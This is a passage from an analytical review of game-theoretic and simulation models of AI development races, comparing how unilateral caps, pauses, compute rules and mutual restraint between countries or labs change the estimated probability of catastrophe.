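Polborn makes the surprising claim that a race between two players is the worst case and that adding competitors reduces recklessness. With more rivals, a small step is less likely to decide who wins. But the harm a player would suffer in a catastrophe it caused hardly changes, because it dies regardless of how many others do.

The claim holds only if the prize is small enough. Going from two players to three lowers the left side of the condition if π is below 1, leaves it unchanged if π is 1, and raises it if π is above 1. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe. Polborn thinks that almost everyone would refuse such a bet, but a government that regards a rival's victory in AI as close to the end of its own state might accept it. If π is 2, a race among three players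 is less safe than a race between two, and it takes at least five players to make the race safer than a race between two.

The condition also covers only small steps. With ten rivals and α = 30, a player gains little by raising its strength by 1 per cent, but raising it by 10 per cent lifts its chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 66. Levels that meet the condition may therefore not be equilibria when players can take larger steps. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium when π is 0.1 and the danger is proportional to x, first by Polborn's formula and then when players may take steps of any size.

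| Rivals | α = 3, formula | α = 3, any step | α = 30, formula | α = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

More rivals still make the race safer, but in a decisive contest the benefit is much smaller than the formula suggests.

The comparison also holds the largest prize fixed. A newcomer may have more to gain than anyone already in the race, in which case it sets the shared risk. If two countries with π = 0.1 and α = 3 acquire a third rival with π = 0.3, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium rises from 6.7 per cent to 15.4 per cent. Other models reach the opposite conclusion to Polborn's. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Polborn's result is therefore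 a weak reason to welcome another country at the frontier.

### Moving first

Polborn remarks in a footnote that if players moved in turn, only the best equilibrium would survive. This holds in the two-country example without a prize, whichever country announces its cap first. In the contest, whether it holds depends on the parameter values.

With α = 3 and two identical rivals, each player's expected payoff at the best equilibrium is −0.02. Losing but surviving is worth 0, so each player would rather lose safely than race. A player who moves first and can't change its choice should choose a strength close to zero, because the rival can then win while taking almost no risk. More generally, when the danger is proportional to x, giving up is better than racing whenever α is larger than 2 + π. A partial unilateral cap achieves little under the weakest-link rule, but complete withdrawal can remove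 the rival's reason to be reckless, provided the rival wanted strength only to win.

The order of moves also matters when the players differ. Suppose one has π = 0.1 and the other π = 0.5. If they choose at the same time, the eager player sets the level, and the chance of catastrophe is 23 per cent. If the eager player goes first, it knows that the cautious player will match its level and go no further, so it gains nothing by loosening. It therefore chooses the level that the cautious player would have accepted, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6.7 per cent. The eager player's payoff rises from −0.04 to 0.17, and the cautious player also gains, without any payment.

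The confident country in the earlier example had to be paid to accept a cap because it lost useful AI. A country that wants AI mainly to stay ahead loses nothing from a cap that its rival matches. But once the rival has matched it, the first country would want to break its own cap, so a law that the next government can repeal is a poor way to commit first.

### One danger point or many separate dangers

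The weakest-link rule in Polborn's model follows from its assumption that every developer faces the same danger point. If the least careful developer turns out to be safe, the more careful ones must be safe too, so their choices add nothing to the risk. The assumption fits a failure that every developer would meet at the same stage, for instance if a common training method stopped producing controllable systems beyond some level of capability. It does not fit thefts, accidents or misuse, which can happen at one laboratory and not at another.

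If one developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, another has a 2 per cent chance, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8 per cent.

| Change | One shared danger point | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11.8% |
| Halve the larger risk | 5% | 6.9% |
| Halve the smaller risk | 10% | 10.9% |

When independent risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. Restraint by the careless developer still reduces that total more, but restraint by the careful one now reduces it too.

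When risks are independent, reducing the risk from many careful developers can matter more than reducing the risk from one careless developer. If one careless developer has a risk of 10 per cent and ten careful ones have a risk of 2 per cent each, the total risk is 26.5 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk lowers the total to 22.4 per cent, while halving the risk of all ten careful ones lowers it to 18.6 per cent. In this case, a policy aimed only at the worst developer would miss most of the danger. A government that sets its own cap therefore has to judge whether developers are exposed to the same unknown failure or to separate ones, and there is little evidence for either.

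### Three ways to be worst placed

People who say that the worst-placed developer sets the danger may mean the one most eager to win, the one furthest behind, or the one least able to make its systems safe. These can be three different countries, since the leader may be the most eager and a follower may have excellent safety engineers.

In Polborn's model only eagerness matters, and nobody starts ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add another kind of eagerness by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies, a guess based on research on war casualties. A state that expects its rival to cut corners cuts more of its own. The less worried country therefore partly sets the care that both take, and the more worried country's fear does not protect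 it.

It is harder to say whether the lagging country takes more risk. The three best-known models differ in whose mistakes can cause a disaster and in what each side knows.

### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

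If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and maximal enmity, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team of capability 1 chooses 0.5 and a team of capability 0.5 chooses 0.25. The stronger team always wins in this model, so a weak team's risk-taking matters only when both teams are weak.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller lead forces the leader to cut corners to stay in front. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a one-sided cap lowers the leader's capability by 0.4 and leaves the follower's unchanged, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. Under these assumptions, a cap in the leading country alone is dangerous even if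 the leader stays in front.

In this model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more danger, contrary to Polborn's result. The effect reverses when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a strong and therefore careful team is then more likely to win.

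### When the weaker side can win by luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend this model to two states and let the weaker one sometimes win by chance. How often this happens depends on the race's decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance determines the outcome. In less decisive races, states gain little by cutting corners, so they take more care.

When capabilities are secret, a state's safety level rises with its own capability, so weaker states run more risk, and they sometimes win. When capabilities are public, both sides are more careful if the gap is large and cut corners if it is small. Public knowledge is safer than secrecy except in very decisive races. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. So a laggard is most dangerous when it doesn't know how far behind it is, or when it knows that it is nearly level with the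 leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper offers only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, chosen to illustrate the model, so the history gives the model little independent support.

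They then drop the winner-only assumption and let overall safety be a weighted average of both sides' safety levels. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight rises, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and the eventual loser, which is more likely to cut corners, counts for more. When neither state knows any capability and enmity is 0.9, their formula implies that each side's safety falls by up to 45 per cent as the loser's weight rises from zero to one half. Each side can free-ride on the other's care when overall safety is an average, but not when the less careful side sets it. A race in which every participant runs dangerous tests may therefore be worse than one in which only the winner does, even if the participants are identical.

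### When a frustrated laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states, either of which can deploy its technology at any time and cause the disaster itself. The states gain knowledge by chance over successive periods, and in each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by e, which is less than 1.

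In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, suppose that it is sure to lose if it waits, that losing costs 0.8 and disaster costs 1, and that deploying now carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster. If deploying also gives it a 9 per cent chance of victory, its expected payoff is −0.11 − 0.8 × 0.8, or −0.75. This is better than the −0.8 from waiting, so it deploys. If the chance of victory is only 1 per cent, the payoff from deploying is about −0.81, so it waits.

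Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. The laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to win. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough, it cuts corners on safety, and the leader may respond by deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can reach the same performance more safely. This also holds when they extend the model to more than two states and when a disaster hurts mainly the state that caused it.

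The model of Stafford and colleagues is less pessimistic about a cap in the leading country than that of Armstrong and colleagues. In it, narrowing the gap reduces the danger if the follower is a capable and frustrated enemy, but increases it if the follower had been too far behind to try. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about whether a follower can do damage before anyone has won. Chinese and American developers already release systems throughout the race, which favours Stafford and colleagues' assumption that it can, though neither model includes the many smaller releases that make up the real race.

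*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. In its laboratory race, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so their position was only part of the explanation.

### Helping the least able

If the country least able to make its systems safe determines the shared risk, the obvious way to reduce that risk is to help that country. In Varian's version of the weakest-link rule, lowering the cost of care for the participant with the highest cost makes everyone safer until another participant becomes the weakest link. A worried country could share safety methods and would benefit even if it got nothing in return.

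Stafford and colleagues describe how safety improvements can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and a state's most powerful technology is risky enough that neither side deploys it. When the chance of disaster in each full deployment falls below about 20 per cent, the sides begin to deploy fully if they are level, and below about 17 per cent they always do. The overall danger can therefore rise as the technology becomes safer, then fall again with further improvements. When enmity is higher, states are already running the risk, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

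The worried country should therefore be wary of giving small improvements to a rival that is holding back out of caution. A rival already deploying its riskiest systems is a better candidate for help, even though it is the one a government would least like to help.

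## Simulations of a cap in one country while a rival races

Most of the models so far don't track calendar time. They show whether a country's choice raises or lowers the danger, but a government that wants to cap its own developers also needs to know how many months it has before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower month by month. Its account of AI progress, which Gan also used in the model of racing labs discussed earlier, comes from his companion paper about a single lab, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

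### The takeoff model step by step

Gan follows AI through what he calls the takeoff period. It starts with the Automated Coder, a system that can do all of a lab's software engineering, and ends with a system that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Capability, F, is 0 at the first milestone and 1 at the second.

A country's stock of compute, K, doubles every six months whatever its developers do. They divide it among serving customers, research that makes models more capable (a share x) and safety research (a share s). At full speed, these shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent. Capability then grows at the rate

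dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

Research speed scales with the square root of research compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The term φ(F), which represents how much AI helps AI research, rises tenfold between the two milestones, so progress starts slowly and accelerates. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, and the lab covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three.

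Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. S grows by 0.086 a month at the usual 5 per cent share of compute, and a little more than twice as fast at 55 per cent. The hazard, here the chance per month of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI, is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the hazard of having a model of capability F in use for a month. The second is the hazard of each step up to a stronger model. A year of safety research at the usual share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If the hazards of all the months add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

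Slowing down lets developers learn more about safety before they reach each level, but it also exposes them for longer to the hazard h(F). At full speed, the hazard climbs from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month, a rate that would give about a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month. The hazard adds up to 1.39, three quarters of it from the last three months, which gives a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe overall.

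In his two-country simulations, Gan adds the countries' hazards together, but hazard rises so steeply with capability that a country far behind adds little to the total.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, so it is faster when the gap is wider.

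Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀ and the follower's own research closes an amount a each month. The gap G then shrinks at the rate a + δG. Solving this gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G reaches zero, which happens after

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δG₀ ÷ a.

The number u is the follower's speed from diffusion divided by its speed from its own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose the leader is six steps ahead and the follower moves one step a month, 0.8 by diffusion and 0.2 by its own research. The raw lead, the time the follower needs to cover the gap at its current speed, is six months. But δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 0.133, and u is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so catching up takes ln 5 ÷ 0.133, about 12 months. Six months after the halt, the follower is still 1.9 steps behind and its speed has dropped to 0.45 steps a month, because there is less left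 to copy. A follower that copied nothing and moved at the same initial speed would have caught up in six months.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 0.2 steps a month in the example. If the leader moves at 0.5 steps a month, the gap settles at 2.25 steps. If the leader later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

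Gan takes the inputs for his simulation from Lifland and colleagues, who put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guess that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up to be consistent, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured. At that share, the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would, so the leader stays ahead as long as it devotes at least 0.86 per cent of its compute to research. This result allows a very tight cap in the leading country, probably tighter than it could adopt in practice without losing its lead.

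### A pause by the leader alone

If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent. There is a 67 per cent chance that the leader causes the first one and a 13 per cent chance that the follower does.

If the leader stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves the freed compute to safety while the follower carries on, the global probability falls from 80 to 29 per cent. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent, so the leader's pause alone achieves 51 of the 53 points of the reduction.

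The pause works so well in the model because the leader's safety knowledge grows by about 2.2 units during the year, more than twice what it would gain at the usual share. Its compute also quadruples, so it moves faster when it restarts and finishes at about month 23, only five months late. It ends with about 3.2 units of knowledge, compared with 1.55 for a leader that never paused, and the hazard of its final model is about a fifth as large.

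Most of that gain disappears if the leader sells the freed compute to customers, and the global probability is then 71 per cent. Some safety learning continues at half the usual speed, but after a pause at the start, the faster restart cancels the rest of the time gained. By the same equations, the leader would finish with slightly less safety knowledge than if it had not paused.

In Gan's simulations, a pause by the leader alone can't last longer than 12 months without the follower overtaking. Gan tests several ways to extend the pause. If the leader halves diffusion, for instance through better security against theft, it can pause for 15.2 months, and the global probability drops to 18 per cent. If the follower's own research speed is cut by a quarter, which is roughly what restrictions on chip sales aim to do, the leader can pause for 13.5 months, and the probability is 24 per cent. Gan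 doesn't account for the cost of either measure.

The follower's agreement is worth much more when the pause is longer. A joint pause of 24 months gives 7 per cent, and one of 36 months gives 2.3 per cent. Gan separately uses a game about monitoring to study whether two governments could keep such a promise.

### Rules that lower the risk at home and raise it in the world

Most proposals would slow the leader without stopping it. Gan compares several rules, assuming the follower races at full speed. The "leader" and "follower" columns give the chance that each country causes the first catastrophe, and may not add up exactly because of rounding. The last column uses a different assumption about the end of the race, discussed below.

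| Rule in the leading country | Global | Leader | Follower | Global if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
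| 25% safety, research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on models used for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The ceiling requires the leader to keep its hazard at or below a fixed level. When the hazard reaches that level, the leader slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. Under the lag, developers may use only older models to help with AI research. Both rules modestly lower the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe, from 75 per cent to 65 under the ceiling and 68 under the lag. But when the follower is included, both raise the global probability, from 80 per cent to 97 under the ceiling and 87 under the lag.

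The 65 per cent can be checked using the ceiling on monthly hazard from Gan's single-lab paper, about 0.049. At full speed the leader reaches this ceiling in month 13, having accumulated a hazard of about 0.20. The rule then keeps the hazard low in any one month, but the leader spends 17 months at the ceiling, which adds 0.83. The total of 1.03 corresponds to a probability of about 65 per cent.

Those 17 months come at the worst time for the rest of the world. In month 13 the leader's capability is about 0.35, which is already dangerous. From then on the leader advances more slowly and the follower gains on it, while learning about safety only half as fast as the leader does. A follower that got near the top of the capability scale by month 30 would carry a hazard of roughly 0.8 a month from its existing models alone, about 16 times the leader's ceiling.

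A fixed split with 5 per cent of compute for research and 25 per cent for safety delays the leader slightly more in total, to about month 33. But the leader spends 26 of those months below a capability of 0.35, where neither country's models are very dangerous. It crosses the rest of the scale in about seven months, which leaves less time for both countries to have dangerous frontier models at once. The global probability is 41 per cent.

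Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. They object to fixed shares because most of the extra time comes at low capability levels. Part of the disagreement comes from Gan's assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive at every capability level, which leaves out one of the main benefits of slowing down late. The rest comes from how much the follower gains from the leader. Lifland and colleagues concede that more time at low capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or imitate the leader's models, and a follower that gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader is an extreme case of that.

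The table also contains a result that counts against caps. Raising the safety share to 25 per cent by reducing the customers' share, without slowing research, gives 57 per cent, a better outcome than the ceiling, the lag or a pause that serves only customers.

### If the follower's danger does not end

All the figures in the "Global" column depend on what Gan calls first-arrival closure, the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes the takeoff period, for example because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other's. This is a strong assumption, because the other country's government may regard such a defence as an attack, and the winner may not be able to carry it out.

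The alternative assumption, independent closure, is that the follower continues until it finishes its own takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is then 99 per cent with racing, 94 per cent with the leader's 12-month pause, which was the best rule in the table, and 86 per cent with the 5 per cent research share. The slowest rule, the 0.85 per cent share, is now the best, at 67 per cent. A very slow leader gives the follower little to copy, so the follower also takes longer and has more time to learn about safety. If the winner instead ends the danger for everyone, a slow leader leaves the follower dangerous for longer.

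Even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 per cent probability under independent closure, compared with 7 per cent under first arrival. Under independent closure, the follower's own care matters more than the length of any pause. When the leader pauses for 12 months, the probability falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety discoveries. These results apply the additive rule at full strength, and they add to the case for sharing safety methods with a rival.

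### Slower takeoffs and closer rivals

In an appendix, Gan doubles the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months and refits the rest of the model. The probability under racing is then 87 per cent. The leader's best pause on its own starts almost 15 months in and still lasts about 12 months, but it leaves a probability of 49 per cent, compared with 29 per cent under the shorter takeoff. A joint pause of 36 months leaves 10.3 per cent instead of 2.3, and nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the follower. Restraint by one country is therefore worth less if the dangerous period is long, because the follower's patience, which determines the length of the pause, hasn't changed.

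Gan also varies how much the follower depends on the leader, while keeping the starting gap at six months. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81, it catches up with a halted leader in 7.6 months. If it copies nothing but keeps its initial speed, it takes 6.0 months, or 4.4 if its research compute also matches the leader's. Gan gives no catastrophe probabilities for these cases, but the longest safe pause shortens as the catch-up time does. The 29 per cent figure therefore applies to a follower that is weak on its own.

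### Three labs inside one country

A national cap also serves to stop a country's own labs from racing each other. Gan's paper on competing labs, which leaves out the foreign follower, suggests how large this benefit might be. Three racing labs each put 50 per cent of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk. Under a rule that sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and run a 5.8 per cent risk. If every lab also had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the risk would be 53.6 per cent with racing and 4.1 per cent under the common rule. The safety requirement alone reduces risk less than one might hope because the racing labs respond by raising their research share to 75 per cent.

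Restraint by a single lab achieves little here. If one lab drops to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35, and the industry's risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of that reduction comes from removing one lab's hazard, which would lower the risk to about 61 per cent even if the others didn't react. A commentary on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, makes the same argument without a model and cites Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would change which lab is in front.

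In the two-country simulation, a pause by the leading country alone captured 96 per cent of the benefit of a joint pause of the same length. The lab's pause achieves much less because the lab is one of three equals, whereas the leading country causes most of the danger, has a rival that depends on it, and ends the race if it wins. If the race continues after the leading country wins, its pause lowers the global risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

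The two papers also conflict in a way that matters for a national cap. The common rule that suits the three labs, 0.06 per cent, would let a foreign follower overtake them after about 14 months. Gan finds that, with the usual 5 per cent for safety, the best constant research share that keeps the country ahead is 2.5 per cent, which leaves a 57 per cent global probability. If delay is limited to 12 months and foreign hazard is not counted, the best common rule for the labs uses 7.7 per cent and leaves 47 per cent.

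### How much of this is assumption

These papers are preprints by one author, who says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and that he checked all of it himself. The published equations reproduce several of his figures, such as the 65 per cent above. The inputs are a bigger worry, because Lifland and colleagues offered the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk and the 40 per cent risk under careful regulation "for the sake of example", in a post they wrote in under a week.

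Gan then needed a figure for the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. He got one by assuming that the careful regulation in the example is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute does not grow. The substantial reduction in risk from a year's pause is therefore built into the simulations, as is the 12-month limit on the leader's pause. The simulations add a comparison between rules and a test of sensitivity to closure. The comparison depends on the assumption that the follower always races, whatever the leader does.

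The case for a short pause weakens quickly if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. He calculates in the single-lab paper that the final model's hazard must fall by a factor of 57 to meet his ceiling, which takes 17.2 months even with all compute on safety. A leader that can delay for a year without losing its lead has 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no rule can both meet the ceiling and keep the lead.

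Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a group that puts the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. When he sets a single country's full-speed risk at 25 per cent, a race between the two countries has a 28 per cent risk. Under the same assumption, the gap between racing and a common rule for the three labs narrows from 69 percentage points to 21.

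None of the two-country results shows which rule is efficient, because the simulations report probabilities of catastrophe and leave out what people lose when AI arrives later. The single-lab paper estimates the loss to customers. In one case, a lab spends a year on safety alone, then repeats the full-speed path a year late with a smaller research share and the spare compute used for safety. It gives up 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. Its own risk falls to 8 per cent, even when safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than Gan assumes. If the 75 per cent is anywhere near right, that loss is small for the reduction in risk. Nobody has done the same calculation for two countries.

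### Putting a FLOP cap into the model

Every rule in the table is about shares of compute, speed or risk, and the model has no individual training runs for a cap to limit. The closest equivalent is xK, the research compute in use at a given time, so a limit on hardware is easier to represent in the model than a limit on total FLOP.

If a government freezes research compute at its level on the first day of the takeoff period while the rest of the country's compute keeps growing, Gan's equation gives a takeoff of about 32 months instead of 18. The research share falls from 50 per cent to a little over 1 per cent by the end, which is still enough to stay ahead. The leader spends about 12 of those months above a capability of 0.35, compared with seven under the 5 per cent share and 17 under the ceiling. A fixed hardware cap therefore slows the leader later than a fixed share does, and it has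 part of the problem that made the ceiling dangerous.

If the government froze research compute at half that level, the takeoff would last about 45 months. From month 29, the leader's share would be below 0.86 per cent, and the follower could overtake the leader. A cap that doubled every six months, in step with the country's compute, would be equivalent to a fixed share and avoid this. Neither Miotti's proposal nor the bills in Congress would raise the limit on such a schedule.

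Under a limit on FLOP per run, developers could still use all their chips for experiments and for many runs below the limit, so algorithms would keep improving and capability would rise, though more slowly. But a limit far enough below existing models to stop progress, as 10^24 FLOP might be, would act like a pause with no end date. In Gan's calibration, the follower catches up after 12 months of such a pause.

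A FLOP cap also leaves developers free to decide how to use the compute they can no longer spend on large runs. Companies would probably sell much of it to customers. In the simulation, the probability is 71 per cent if they do and 29 per cent if they don't. To get the lower figure, a government would have to add a separate requirement, such as the 25 per cent minimum for published safety research that Lifland and colleagues suggest, and send auditors to check that the chips were being used for it.

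## Models of mutual restraint, with and without an agreement

Gan's simulations assume that the follower races regardless of what the leader does. A real rival would see the leader's cap and might adopt its own. Each government could then hold back on the understanding that if one speeds up, the other will too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two rivals would do this without a treaty. They model profit-maximising firms and say only that the results might also apply to competition between the US and China.

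### Frontier risk and a rising safety threshold

Each firm can raise its capability at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Under the frontier rule, the hazard of catastrophe depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it is zero if that firm is at or below it. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

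Under this rule, a cap in the lagging country does not improve safety by itself, and a cap in the leading country works only until the lagging country catches up. If the leader is already above the threshold, its existing models stay dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up with them.

The rule also depends on both firms having the same threshold. Suppose the leader has capability 10 and can control systems up to 10, while the follower has capability 8 and can control systems only up to 6. The follower is then the dangerous one, and restraint by the leader does not help. A common threshold is plausible if developers share their safety methods, but much less plausible for rival states.

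A firm's profit grows at the proportional rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's capability increases. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

### What pacing is worth to the pair

Suppose that the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both keep pace with it, they run no risk, and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of r, their future profits are worth

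1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

times the current year's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a catastrophe may end them. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, racing is worth

1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is at least as good as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by slowing down. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.02, the threshold is a hazard of 0.01, or roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. With a discount rate of 0.05 and a hazard of 0.02, pacing is worth 25 years of current profits, compared with 20 for racing.

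This comparison shows which of two joint outcomes the firms prefer, but it leaves out everyone else. At a hazard of 0.005, both firms do better by racing, while the rest of the world bears the risk without getting the profits. The comparison also doesn't show what the firms will do when each decides for itself.

### Three regions of risk

Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, and that neither firm would want to change from any position. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it. Once they are level, the firms race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it.

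A firm loses less profit by slowing down if its rival slows too. For example, if α = 0.06 and β = 0.04 (which keeps the difference at 0.02) and the hazard is 0.02, a leader that gives up one year's worth of racing while its rival races on loses about 6 per cent of its later profits and avoids at most 4 percentage points of risk. If both firms give up that year, each loses only 2 per cent. Both would therefore prefer slowing down together to racing on, but neither would slow down alone.

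| Hazard a year | Which strategies are equilibria | Better for the two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | Racing and pacing | Pacing |
| Above 0.03 | Pacing | Pacing |

The lower cutoff for the equilibria, (1 − g)(α − β), is the same as in the payoff comparison. A firm that races always gets at least the value of joint racing, so pacing cannot last if that value is higher than the value of pacing. Above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, a leader would rather slow down even against a rival that never does. Between the two cutoffs, the firms can both end up racing even though both would prefer to pace. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

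In the middle region, governments could therefore reach the better outcome with separate caps, provided each cap depends on the other side's. They would need shared expectations about what each would do, which talks could help with, but not payments or a court. The caps would have to change with safety knowledge. Like Miotti's ceiling, the limit in FLOP might have to fall as algorithms improve, even while the permitted capability rose.

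Waiting too long can make restraint impossible. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, pausing means years of danger without growth. In the example with a hazard of 0.02, they pause only if safety research will catch up within about nine years, and otherwise race. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, but when the hazard rises linearly with distance, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

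Fudenberg and Koh find that when a lead is very profitable, the two firms can each earn more by taking turns racing than by both pacing.

### When one side gains more from racing

Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms have different profits and respond to past behaviour. Each firm paces until one departs from the threshold, after which both race forever. If the hazard is low enough for the threat of racing to be credible, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to racing.

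Suppose that the two countries start with equal profits, and that in a race the first country's profits grow by 2 per cent a year and the second's by 5 per cent. The hazard is 0.024, and g and the discount rate are as before. The first country values pacing at 25 and racing at 18.5. The second values pacing at 40 and racing at 41.7. Pacing has the higher combined value, 65 against about 60, but the second country will race. As under the weakest-link rule, the country that wants restraint least decides whether it happens. A payment of between 1.7 and 6.5 from the first country to the second would make both prefer to pace.

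### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each side sees the other's capability immediately, but companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which rivals cannot see an internal model and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms in the example could tolerate a lag of almost 16 years at a hazard of 0.02, but only 15 months at 0.011, just above the lower cutoff. If all the rates in the example were ten times higher, as they might be during rapid AI progress, these times would be ten times shorter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest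 that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. The danger from models in internal use, which they leave out, would be another reason to have one.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, danger comes only from advancing the frontier, and a firm that stops can't start again. Suppose two firms share a fixed prize, a ten-year lead gives a firm 88 per cent of it, and the hazard rises by 0.01 with each year of progress. By the paper's formulas, the firms stop after between 5.2 and 10 years of progress, with a 13 to 39 per cent chance of catastrophe by then. Since the prize is fixed, both would be better off never starting. They race even though each sees immediately when the other stops.

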